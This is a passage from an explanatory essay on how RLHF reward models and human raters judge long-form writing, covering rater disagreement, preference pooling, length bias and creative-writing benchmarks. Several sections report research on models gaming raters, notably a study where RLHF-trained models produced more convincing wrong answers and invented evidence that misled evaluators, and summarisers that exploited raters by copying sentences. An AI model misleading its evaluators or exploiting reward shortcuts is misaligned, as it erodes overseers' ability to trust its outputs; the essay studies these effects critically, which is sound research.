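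The model's accuracy also varied with the quality being judged, averaging 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that readers can judge technical validity mostly from the proposal itself, but need to know what already exists to judge innovativeness. Judging whether a metaphor is fresh similarly depends on what else the reader has read, though the study did not cover prose.

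### Why close comparisons are worth keeping

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that training only on pairs where raters agree discards useful information. They started with comparisons of Reddit post summaries released by Stiennon and colleagues, including some comparisons that many people had judged. Raters split 11 to 11 over two similar summaries of a post about a road trip. For a post about a relationship with a separated man, all 22 raters chose a clear summary over a muddled one.

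Gooding and Mansoor point out that agreement partly measures how far apart two texts are in quality. To test how agreement affects training, they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one selected at random. On 1,267 new comparisons, the model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the model trained on the low-agreement set was by far the least accurate.

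The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the models learned. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For coherence, the correlation was 0.54 after training on the spread, 0.35 after training on the highest-agreement pairs and −0.13 after training on the lowest. For factual consistency with the source, training on the highest-agreement pairs gave the best result, 0.75, while the spread gave 0.35. This was one small experiment on summaries, but the results fit the idea that raters agree most easily about gross faults and that a model needs some harder comparisons to learn about structure.

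Benchmark designers often filter out disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) draws on a set of creative-writing pairs limited to those where at least two of three professional raters agree and the scores differ by at least 1 point on a scale from 0 to 3. This filtering gives clearer answers to test against, but it leaves out many of the close calls an editor would have to make.

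### What pooling does to a divided readership

Suppose developers keep every comparison, and 60% of readers prefer essay A to essay B. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a difference in score:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either essay, and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. When it writes one of the two essays, it writes A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of readers prefer B. If this happens across many stylistic choices, the model's prose can become more uniform than its raters' tastes.

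The mix of raters therefore matters a great deal. In the imitation experiment, literary readers chose ChatGPT's ordinary passages about 19% of the time, while the other readers chose them 62% of the time. If a developer collected nine choices from the other readers for every one from the literary readers, about 58% of the pooled choices would favour ChatGPT. With the same β and equal starting odds, the best policy would then write ChatGPT's kind of passage about 96% of the time, even though literary readers usually reject it.

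Zhang and colleagues found that reward models score one answer well above the other even when raters disagree, although nearly equal scores could in principle limit the damage. In one model, which they trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. In ordinary Bradley–Terry models, a small gap was no better than guessing as a sign of disagreement. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, it identified the divided one between 44% and 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the training data included every rater's vote instead of only the majority's choice. An LLM judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73% of its agreed ones.

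The formula gives two texts the same score when readers are evenly split between them, so it does not cause this. But a reward model has to predict scores for texts it has never seen, and it has probably learned to reward, in general, the features that divide readers, such as length and format.

With more than two texts, pooling has a stranger effect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, with enough data on evenly sampled pairs, the fitted scores rank texts by their Borda count. This is the average probability that a rater prefers the text to each of the alternatives. Take a plain draft, an ornate draft and a florid one. Suppose 60% of readers rank them in that order, while 40% rank the ornate draft first, the florid one second and the plain one last:

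| Draft | Preferred to plain | Preferred to ornate | Preferred to florid | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Ornate | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Florid | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The ornate draft scores highest, although 60% of readers prefer the plain draft to it. Without the florid draft in the data, the plain draft would have scored highest. A text's score therefore depends partly on which other texts the raters saw.

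Pooling can also hurt a minority with strong preferences, because comparisons do not record how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training on pooled comparisons would make it omit the grants, even though a few users need that information badly. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone.

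### Scores that keep the disagreement

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each text a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simplest version, the model predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each text, and the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. A text that everyone finds acceptable gets a small spread, and one that some readers love and others hate gets a large one.

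Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a method for detecting hidden differences in raters' standards. They used chat comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the model had no labels showing which was which. The texts themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected the difference.

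They then scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, so that an answer did well only if it was acceptable by both standards. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for one version of the new method. The same caution could easily make prose worse, because a rule that penalises anything some readers dislike would count against the passage about the father who sold string and favour competent but bland writing. A developer who wanted distinctive writing might do better to score texts by the top of the range.

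Later tests have shown a modest benefit. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that also used the strength of raters' preferences. It predicted raters' choices about as accurately as an ordinary reward model, and identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A version based on the original method did so 55% and 57% of the time, and was much worse at predicting which answer raters preferred.

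Different means and spreads can fit the same votes. If 60% of readers choose A, the means might differ by 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or by 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes resolving this ambiguity by adding rough quality labels for individual texts. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it describes two opposed camps poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that raters' scores often form separate clusters, and trained a model that can predict a distribution with several peaks. The model predicted several peaks more often for answers that divided raters more.

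A distribution can represent disagreement among readers, but a developer still has to decide which readers to please. Personal reward models avoid this choice by scoring a text for a particular reader u, so the score becomes r(x, y, u). A reader who likes ornate prose and one who likes plain prose could then each get what they want.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can pick the answer that suits a particular user, using 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. For each question, they had a language model write one answer that met the user's own criteria and one that avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they tested, picked the answer that met the criteria 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, without seeing information about the user. Four methods designed for personal preferences scored between 49% and 68%,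 and one of them was no better than guessing.

This doesn't show that personal reward models can't work. The data had only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods meant to learn from several of a person's choices. These methods also used a smaller model than Gemini. The answers that ignored a user's criteria were slightly less relevant and helpful overall, which may have helped models that had no information about the user. The practical problem for long prose is that each reader would have to judge several long texts before the model could predict their taste well.

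### When trained readers agree

The case that readers share a standard is strongest for people who read and write for a living. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight creative-writing experts how they would judge a short story, and condensed the 126 answers into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned, whether the story avoids clichés and whether it has a meaning below the surface. Ten other experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers, applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the rest from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts judged each story.

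Experts agreed more on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69) than on which ones it passed (an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.41). The magazine stories passed 84.7% of the tests, while the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. Experts ranked the magazine story first of four 89% of the time.

When the language models took over the judging, they agreed with the experts about as often as chance would predict. The average kappa between each model and the experts' majority verdict was 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current LLM judges, but it does show that applying the tests took more than fluent reading.

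The *New Yorker* stories were much better than those by the models of 2023, so Gooding and Mansoor's point about easy comparisons applies here. Experts might agree about this well even if all they shared was the ability to tell a published story from a machine's. The later imitation experiment is a harder test. Once the models had trained on the authors' books, literary readers slightly preferred the models' passages, so spotting the machine could no longer settle most comparisons. Yet these readers' agreement on quality rose, so they were evidently responding to something in the individual passages.

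Any preferences that readers share may be difficult to write down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million everyday judgements, such as book deals, magazine selections and readers' votes. They compared models that used only written criteria and programmed checks with models that also learned directly from the texts. In creative writing, humour and peer review, the criteria and checks accounted for only 61% to 85% of the preference that the fuller models could predict. Individual whims and random noise should not be predictable from the text alone, so the remainder looks like a shared preference not covered by the criteria and checks. Some of it could still come from other influences, such as the popularity of a genre, though Spangher and colleagues tried to remove these.

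In *Art or Artifice?*, the experts agreed most on whether a story had an original theme and whether it had a subtext (kappa of 0.66 for both). They agreed least on whether the story balanced scene and summary and whether its parts formed a coherent whole (0.27 for both). Experts passed about half of the stories on coherence, so lopsided answers can't explain the low kappa. They disagreed about coherence even though each story took only a few minutes to read.

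## What raters notice and miss in long texts

Raters who agree about a text may all have missed the same thing. Designers of psychological tests call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too little is reliable but not valid. Rater agreement concerns reliability, so even a high score on an agreement measure such as kappa doesn't show whether raters judged an essay's argument or only its length.

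Adding raters can't fix a lack of validity, and it can make the majority wrong more often. Suppose one of two stories has livelier sentences but contradicts itself, and raters choose it unless they notice the contradiction. If each rater has a 70% chance of noticing, a majority of three picks the consistent story 78% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, a majority of three picks it 35% of the time, and a majority of fifteen 21%.

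Raters are probably less likely to notice contradictions in a long story, because they have to remember early details, such as a character's fever, for much longer.

### What the reading costs

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated that their raters took 2.5 minutes to read a passage of about 600 tokens. That is roughly 450 words, which gives a reading speed of 180 words a minute. At that speed, 10,000 preference comparisons would take:

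| | 200-word texts | 5,000-word texts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading per comparison | 2.2 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Words in all | 4 million | 100 million |
| Reading in all | 370 hours | 9,260 hours |
| Cost at $20 an hour | $7,400 | $185,000 |

Reading the longer texts would take one person about five years of full-time work, not counting time to reread or think about the choice. With three raters per pair, the cost would be about $556,000. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000 and adds that developers throw out much of the first batches. Large developers could therefore afford the reading, but they would need to ensure that raters actually did it.

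Ranking several essays at once would reduce the reading time per comparison. Nine 5,000-word essays take a little over four hours to read, or about 7 minutes for each of the 36 pairs. But the comparisons are not independent, since a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The rater would also have to remember all nine essays.

### Crowd workers and teachers

Most of the direct evidence on what raters miss dates from 2019 to 2024. The models in these studies are now obsolete, but the studies are still useful evidence about readers.

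Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared crowd workers with three English teachers. The raters scored 200 stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, a model from 2019, on scales from 1 to 5. No story was longer than 150 words. The average scores for coherence were:

| Raters | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
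| Crowd workers, one kind of story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Crowd workers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| Teachers, one kind of story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 |

Crowd workers gave human stories and GPT-2's stories similar scores when they saw only one kind at a time. The teachers rated the two kinds a week apart and still scored GPT-2's much lower. Yet the teachers hardly agreed about individual stories. On the coherence of the human stories, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14, the same as for one of the groups of crowd workers. The teachers' average scores still separated coherent stories from incoherent ones better than the crowd workers' did.

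Many crowd workers had barely read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. One had a median of 13 seconds, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. The workers earned 20 cents a story, which comes to $55 an hour at 13 seconds a story and about $10 an hour at 70 seconds, the teachers' average for the human stories. Lambert suggests in the Interconnects essay *Why AI writing is mid* that payment per item also gives raters a slight financial reason to prefer simpler answers, because rich or complex ones take longer to read.

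The teachers spent longer on GPT-2's stories than on the human ones, 87 seconds instead of 70, because they were trying to work out what the author could have meant. They found coherence the hardest quality to judge in GPT-2's stories, although it had been easy in the human ones. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent scale. If raters needed the same number of 5,000-word essays, they would have to read for five to nine hours before their scores were consistent.

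RLHF already uses side-by-side comparisons, the format in which the crowd workers did better. But those workers compared GPT-2's stories with human ones, whereas the two texts in an RLHF comparison often come from the same model and may share faults. Replacing crowd workers with teachers is a more promising remedy, and it costs little for short texts. Karpinska and colleagues paid $187.50 for teachers to rate 200 stories and $144 for crowd workers.

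### What attentive raters miss

Attentive raters still make mistakes, and they tend to make the same ones. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They requested an authoritative tone in some prompts and a cautious one in others. Crowd workers marked errors in the texts, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

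In an earlier round of the same study, workers passed more than 97% of the attention checks. Their agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, which the researchers considered good. When the researchers checked the texts with varied tones, they found more factual errors than the workers had, and the difference was largest for assertive texts. Workers reported more factual errors than usual in cautious texts, although the researchers found fewer than usual. The workers seem to have been fairly reliable but to have shared a bias, although the researchers' marks aren't an independent standard.

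Tone made no significant difference to how many contradictions the workers reported, but their general impression of a text did. In the attention checks, which paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt, workers reported more contradictions, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a text contradict itself. Goyal and colleagues' raters similarly let bad grammar lower their scores for coherence. Raters may also favour familiar-sounding text over other text of equal quality, a tendency called typicality bias.

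Specialists look for different things. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, such as biology and law, to compare answers to questions from Reddit and explain their choices. The researchers then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for an earlier project:

- Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, and crowd workers 20 times.
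- Completeness decided the choice for experts 12 times, and for crowd workers 6 times.
- Crowd workers were far more likely to choose an answer for being concise or specific.
- Both groups most often based their decision on how easy the answer was to understand.

The two groups judged different questions, so some of the contrast may come from the material. But it fits an earlier finding, cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), that crowd workers tend to judge a text by its form rather than its content. The experts needed 15 to 30 minutes per question, although even the longest answers in the study, the human ones about history, averaged only 356 words. They must have spent most of that time checking, thinking and writing their explanations, so the reading hours calculated above are a minimum.

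More recent work tries to match raters to the material. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts wrote their own research questions and compared the reports that models produced, making 75 comparisons over 25 questions. People who already know what a good answer needs should be less likely to judge by surface features. This approach could work for essays on a rater's own subject, but it would be harder to apply to fiction, where nobody can specify in advance what a good story must contain.

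### When a model learns from raters' shortcuts

Raters' shortcuts do more damage once a model trains on their judgments. Ziegler and colleagues told the people rating their models' summaries to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but did not mention copying. After training on 60,000 human labels, the models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for the posts and 84% for the articles.

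Raters liked the first three sentences of the source slightly better than the models' summaries, so the models had not found an especially good selection of sentences. Raters also preferred those first three sentences to the human summaries 97% and 89% of the time. Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 post summaries and 29 article summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But they concluded that the quality their raters had judged did not match the quality they wanted. Some raters had apparently checked mainly for copying, which is quick to do.

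The same pool of raters provided the training labels and evaluated the finished models, so the shortcut affected both training and evaluation, and the models appeared to have succeeded. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". Blind tests with a separate group of skilled readers would avoid the problem.

A later study seemed to show that RLHF teaches models to exploit raters' limits. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave a model questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and had it choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but at 180 words a minute they could have read only about a seventh of it.

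After one version of the model was trained with a reward model fitted to general chat preferences, evaluators' approval of its answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. Results were similar with a reward model made for the question-answering task, and in a programming task where evaluators had ten minutes.

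Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators caught the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The arguments were better as prose, but training had removed the incoherence that evaluators had used as a sign of a wrong answer.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they found with the set-up when they tried to reproduce the training result. The code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the passage, so the reward could depend on how plausible an argument sounded but not on whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages,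 switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

They also put the cuts back while keeping the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result may have depended partly on the older model. They retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that cutting inputs is common outside the largest AI companies. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long references.

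The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it does not affect the finding that hurried readers often accept a well-argued wrong answer. The reply is also more persuasive for long prose than for question answering. A rater who spends three minutes on a 5,000-word essay has to judge most of it by how it sounds, much like a reward model that never received the passage.

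### Judging a book in pieces

If raters can't judge a long text well, developers can give them shorter ones. Leike and colleagues had suggested this kind of help for judging a novel, and Wu and colleagues tried it on summaries of whole books, which averaged over 100,000 words. Their method has five steps:

1. A program splits the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens.
2. A version of GPT-3 summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. Its input includes the summaries of earlier passages, for context.
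3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the same model summarises the result. This repeats at higher levels until one summary covers the whole book.
4. At any level, raters can compare two summaries of the same input. They judge each summary only against that input, which at the higher levels consists of other summaries.
5. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. Each summary earns its own reward, and nothing passes between levels.

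Raters made three comparisons per passage, which reduced the time to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours on average. The researchers estimated that raters could have summarized at most 2,000 books in the time they spent producing 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons.

To test the method, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write a summary and rate the other summaries. The largest model (175 billion parameters) did clearly better when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained only to imitate human summaries. Raters gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, a score human summaries sometimes received, but on average the model's summaries were still much worse. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level, because errors from each level carried over to the next.

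The summaries were particularly weak in coherence. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. Given only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, the model described a marriage proposal. The researchers thought that further training on the top-level summaries might help, but training on all levels worked no better than training on the first small section of each book. One possible reason is that raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

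Some of this was due to the models of 2021. In a later study by Chang and colleagues, most sentences in GPT-4's merged summaries had no coherence errors, so a stronger model can produce a fairly coherent summary from pieces. But this doesn't show that raters can judge the coherence of a long text from its pieces.

In a book-length version of the lighthouse story, with 9,000 words between the fever and the rocks, raters who read individual passages would find nothing wrong. With passages of this size, the two facts first appear together at the third level, after each has been summarised twice. If a detail has a 70% chance of surviving each summary, both survive with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. In the other 76% of cases, no rater sees the contradiction. Summaries can also create contradictions, as when a model left out that Ahuja and colleagues' dragon had woken up.

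Better summaries could reduce these losses for plot, but not for pace, voice and rhythm, because a summary replaces the prose that raters are supposed to judge. Wu and colleagues mention a similar limit with love or resentment that builds slowly through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. Goyal and colleagues' annotators agreed much more when they read a few sentences at a time, but they mostly marked errors that a reader can point to in a particular sentence. Splitting the task made the annotators' judgements more reliable by narrowing what they assessed.

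### Critiques that point to the flaw

A model can also help raters by writing a critique of the whole text. For the lighthouse story, a critique could quote the sentence about the fever and the one about the brother's shout. The rater then checks only those two sentences and any context needed to understand them, which takes a few minutes instead of an hour. Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it, and RLHF itself relies on the same asymmetry.

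Wen and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), whose critics looked for bugs in code, as examples of this approach. They also note that most studies of assistance for raters, unlike the one by Saunders and colleagues, don't test it on subtle, misleading errors. Tests on obvious errors are weak evidence of how much critiques would help with long texts, because raters can often find those errors without help.

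Imperfect critiques can still be useful. A rater can check and reject a false alarm, and in Chang and colleagues' study GPT-4 raised false alarms about as often as human proofreaders did. Missed flaws are a bigger problem, because a rater who relies on the critique may assume that a text with no reported flaws has none. Wan and Chen's LLM judge listed a smaller share of the contradictions as stories got longer, so critiques may become less complete on the texts where raters need them most. Their remedy, having the judge check one stretch at a time, could work for critiques too. It would help less with an essay whose argument gradually drifts, since there may be no two contradictory sentences to quote.

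## Whether reward models learn to recognise good writing

Researchers test a reward model on pairs of texts that people have judged but that were not in its training data. The model scores both texts, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the text people chose gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy usually can't reach 100%, because raters disagree. If they split 83 to 17 on every pair, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater 83% of the time.

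High accuracy shows only that a reward model can tell apart the kinds of text in the test. Suppose that in 80% of pairs, the losing text contains a factual error or ignores the instruction. A model that catches all of these and guesses on the rest would score 90% without having learned anything about prose. Results on general benchmarks may partly reflect the ability to catch such errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models reach 95% on the objective tasks in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark that emphasises unsafe answers, factual errors and failures to follow instructions.

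### Length as a shortcut

Length is another easy signal. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared reward models with a rule that always chose the longer answer. They used human comparisons of answers to general questions, votes on answers to technical questions, and chat replies with machine-made labels:

| | General questions | Technical questions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
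| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after training on length-balanced pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Share of the policy's gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For general questions, the reward model beat the length rule by only 6 points. When the researchers balanced the training pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, its accuracy fell almost to chance. The model had apparently learned little besides length, although balancing also discards data, which may explain some of the fall. The policy trained against this reward model wrote answers averaging 230 tokens instead of 100. The other two reward models had clearly learned more.

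Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual pairs during training. For most pairs, the model never learned to give the two answers clearly different scores. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, including when it was wrong. This suggests that a reward model could miss good writing even if raters had noticed it, because it learns about length from a few easy pairs and almost nothing from the pairs where people had subtler reasons for their choice.

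Developers have since tried to remove this bias. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rewrite answers to be longer or shorter while keeping their meaning. If a long answer A beats a short answer B but usually loses once cut to B's length, they conclude that length decided the comparison and retrain the model with B as the winner. They also train it to score A above versions of the same length with worse content.

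This approach assumes that an editor can change a text's length without changing its quality, which is more reasonable for factual answers than for essays or stories. One of the content edits replaces figurative language with literal description. A model trained on such pairs might learn to reward metaphors in general, including the worn ones that skilled readers dislike.

Some attempts to correct reward models' preference for length have also gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score answers to school maths questions, including wrong answers and both concise and wordy versions of correct ones. An older model favoured the wordy versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, penalised wordiness so heavily that they scored some concise wrong answers above long correct ones. Scores also depended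 on how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models, and the simple correction that reduced length bias did not work well for this style bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks can also affect scores.

### A test without obvious errors

Ying and colleagues built a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench to test how well models choose between texts when neither contains an obvious error. Two creative-writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from eulogies to advertising copy. One task is to write a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each task, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear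 departures from the prompt.

Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining texts after eight hours of training. They gave 0 to unusable texts, 1 to formulaic ones, 2 to competent but predictable ones, and 3 to texts creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least 1 point, and the texts had no large difference in length or other confounding differences.

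One study tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy across the two languages, and fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The researchers also tested three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the best of these scored 81.8%. They concluded that current RLHF methods mainly train reward models to detect errors, and that judging style may require explicit reasoning.

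Disagreement among readers can't easily explain the low scores, because the filter removed most of the closely matched pairs. In English, the winning texts averaged 2.91 out of 3 and the losing ones 1.60, so most comparisons paired a publishable text with one that was at best competent.

### How well the figures hold up

The 81.8% is a single model's score on the English pairs. The other two generative models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and the average for all three across both languages is about 65%. That is 12 points above the standard models' average, whereas the paper emphasises a 29-point gap. One of the weaker generative models is the same size as the best one and belongs to the same family, but it started from a different language model. Reasoning before the verdict therefore can't fully explain the high score.

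Ying and colleagues describe the standard models' average as indistinguishable from chance, but averaging hides individual models that did better or worse than chance. A model that guessed on 1,200 pairs would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests. One standard model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, far outside that range. Nine of the fourteen LLM judges also beat chance in English, and the best reached 68.7%. Others did worse than chance. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, so it tended to choose the text the annotators had rejected.

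One row in the table of results may also be a copying error. Two of the standard models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other, which is very unlikely for models of such different sizes. If a row is wrong, the 52.7% average is unreliable, as is the claim that larger standard models do no better. Nvidia built AceMath-7B to judge mathematics, so its failure on poems isn't much evidence about reward models in general.

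The largest differences between genres come from very small samples. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were about 11 pairs, although the paper's stated minimum is 20 per category. AceMath-7B's 18.2% would then be 2 correct out of 11. A model that guessed at random would score that low or lower about 3% of the time, and at least that far from 50% in either direction about 7% of the time. Among 21 models, one or two scores that extreme would be unsurprising.

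The texts were also weakly matched for length. The winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. Always choosing the longer text might therefore score well above 50%. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 81.8% reflects a judgement of style.

The benchmark shows that several widely used reward models were poor at choosing between competent pieces of writing. But it didn't test any standard reward models trained on comparisons of creative writing, so it doesn't rule out that they could learn to do this. The judges also date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

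### Other tests and what their labels measure

Three other projects trained reward models specifically for stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, used votes by Reddit users. *StoryAlign* combined scores from language models with human checks. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, used judgements by professional screenwriters. The best results were:

| Test | Guessing | Best existing model | Best model trained for the task |
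|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench, 2,480 pairs | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| StoryAlign, 1,133 sets of four stories | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Screenwriters' judgements, 500 pairs | 50% | 62.0% | 68.3% |

These figures aren't directly comparable, partly because choosing the best of four stories is harder than choosing the better of two. For example, if the three losing stories are equally good and a model's odds of ranking the winner above any one of them are 5.9 to 1, an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 66% chance of picking the best of four, or 5.9 / (5.9 + 3), and an 86% chance of picking the better of two, or 5.9 / 6.9. StoryAlign's results therefore look the strongest of the three, but its labels are the hardest to interpret.

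LitBench's stories come from a forum where users write short fiction from prompts. Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the winner had clearly more votes despite being posted later and having less time to collect them. They then balanced the pairs for length, because the longer story had won 65% of the time. A small reward model trained without the length balancing reached only 70% accuracy despite having far more pairs, and it strongly favoured longer stories.

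The votes record what Reddit readers enjoyed. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. In one, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then starts to wash her hair, because she has been in the shower all along. Some losing stories had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but these flaws didn't generally set them apart. The votes therefore seem to reflect more than whether a story has errors, though a good punchline is only one kind of literary merit.

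The trained model's accuracy also fell sharply on other kinds of text. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowd workers compared the story the trained model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The workers chose the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time, even though these pairs had the largest differences in score. On four tests based on experts' writing or edits, the model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67% and was close to chance on three.

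StoryAlign's labels have three sources:

- In 509 of the 1,133 sets, the winner is a story by a Reddit user and the other three are by language models. Annotators only had to confirm that the human story was best, and the researchers dropped sets where they were unsure.
- In 394 sets, four language models had largely agreed on a ranking of model-written stories. Annotators checked it, and the original ranking stood if they couldn't decide.
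- In 230 sets, the language models disagreed and annotators ranked the stories themselves.

Only about a fifth of the labels come from people ranking the stories from scratch. A model could match the others by agreeing with other language models or by recognising human authorship. One LLM scoring method picked the winner 94% of the time when language models had written all the stories, but only 54% of the time when one was human. The 94% is less impressive because scores from language models had helped to set most of those labels.

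Existing reward models generally did worse on the sets with a human story, where they tended to score the model-written stories higher. Across the whole benchmark, several scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The team's own reward model did better on the sets with a human story, but some of its training pairs had taught it to score human stories above versions that a language model had deliberately made worse.

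In an earlier attempt, the researchers used original human continuations as the winners and language models' continuations as the losers, and the resulting reward model scored below 30%. They suspected that it had learned superficial differences between human and machine writing. They then switched to pairs in which language models wrote both continuations, but only the winner was written with access to the human version. The final model may still have some of this problem, because it tends to choose stories with more very short and very long sentences than the benchmark's winners have. The researchers suggest that it may treat this unevenness, typical of human writing, as a sign of quality.

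### Whether written reasoning helps

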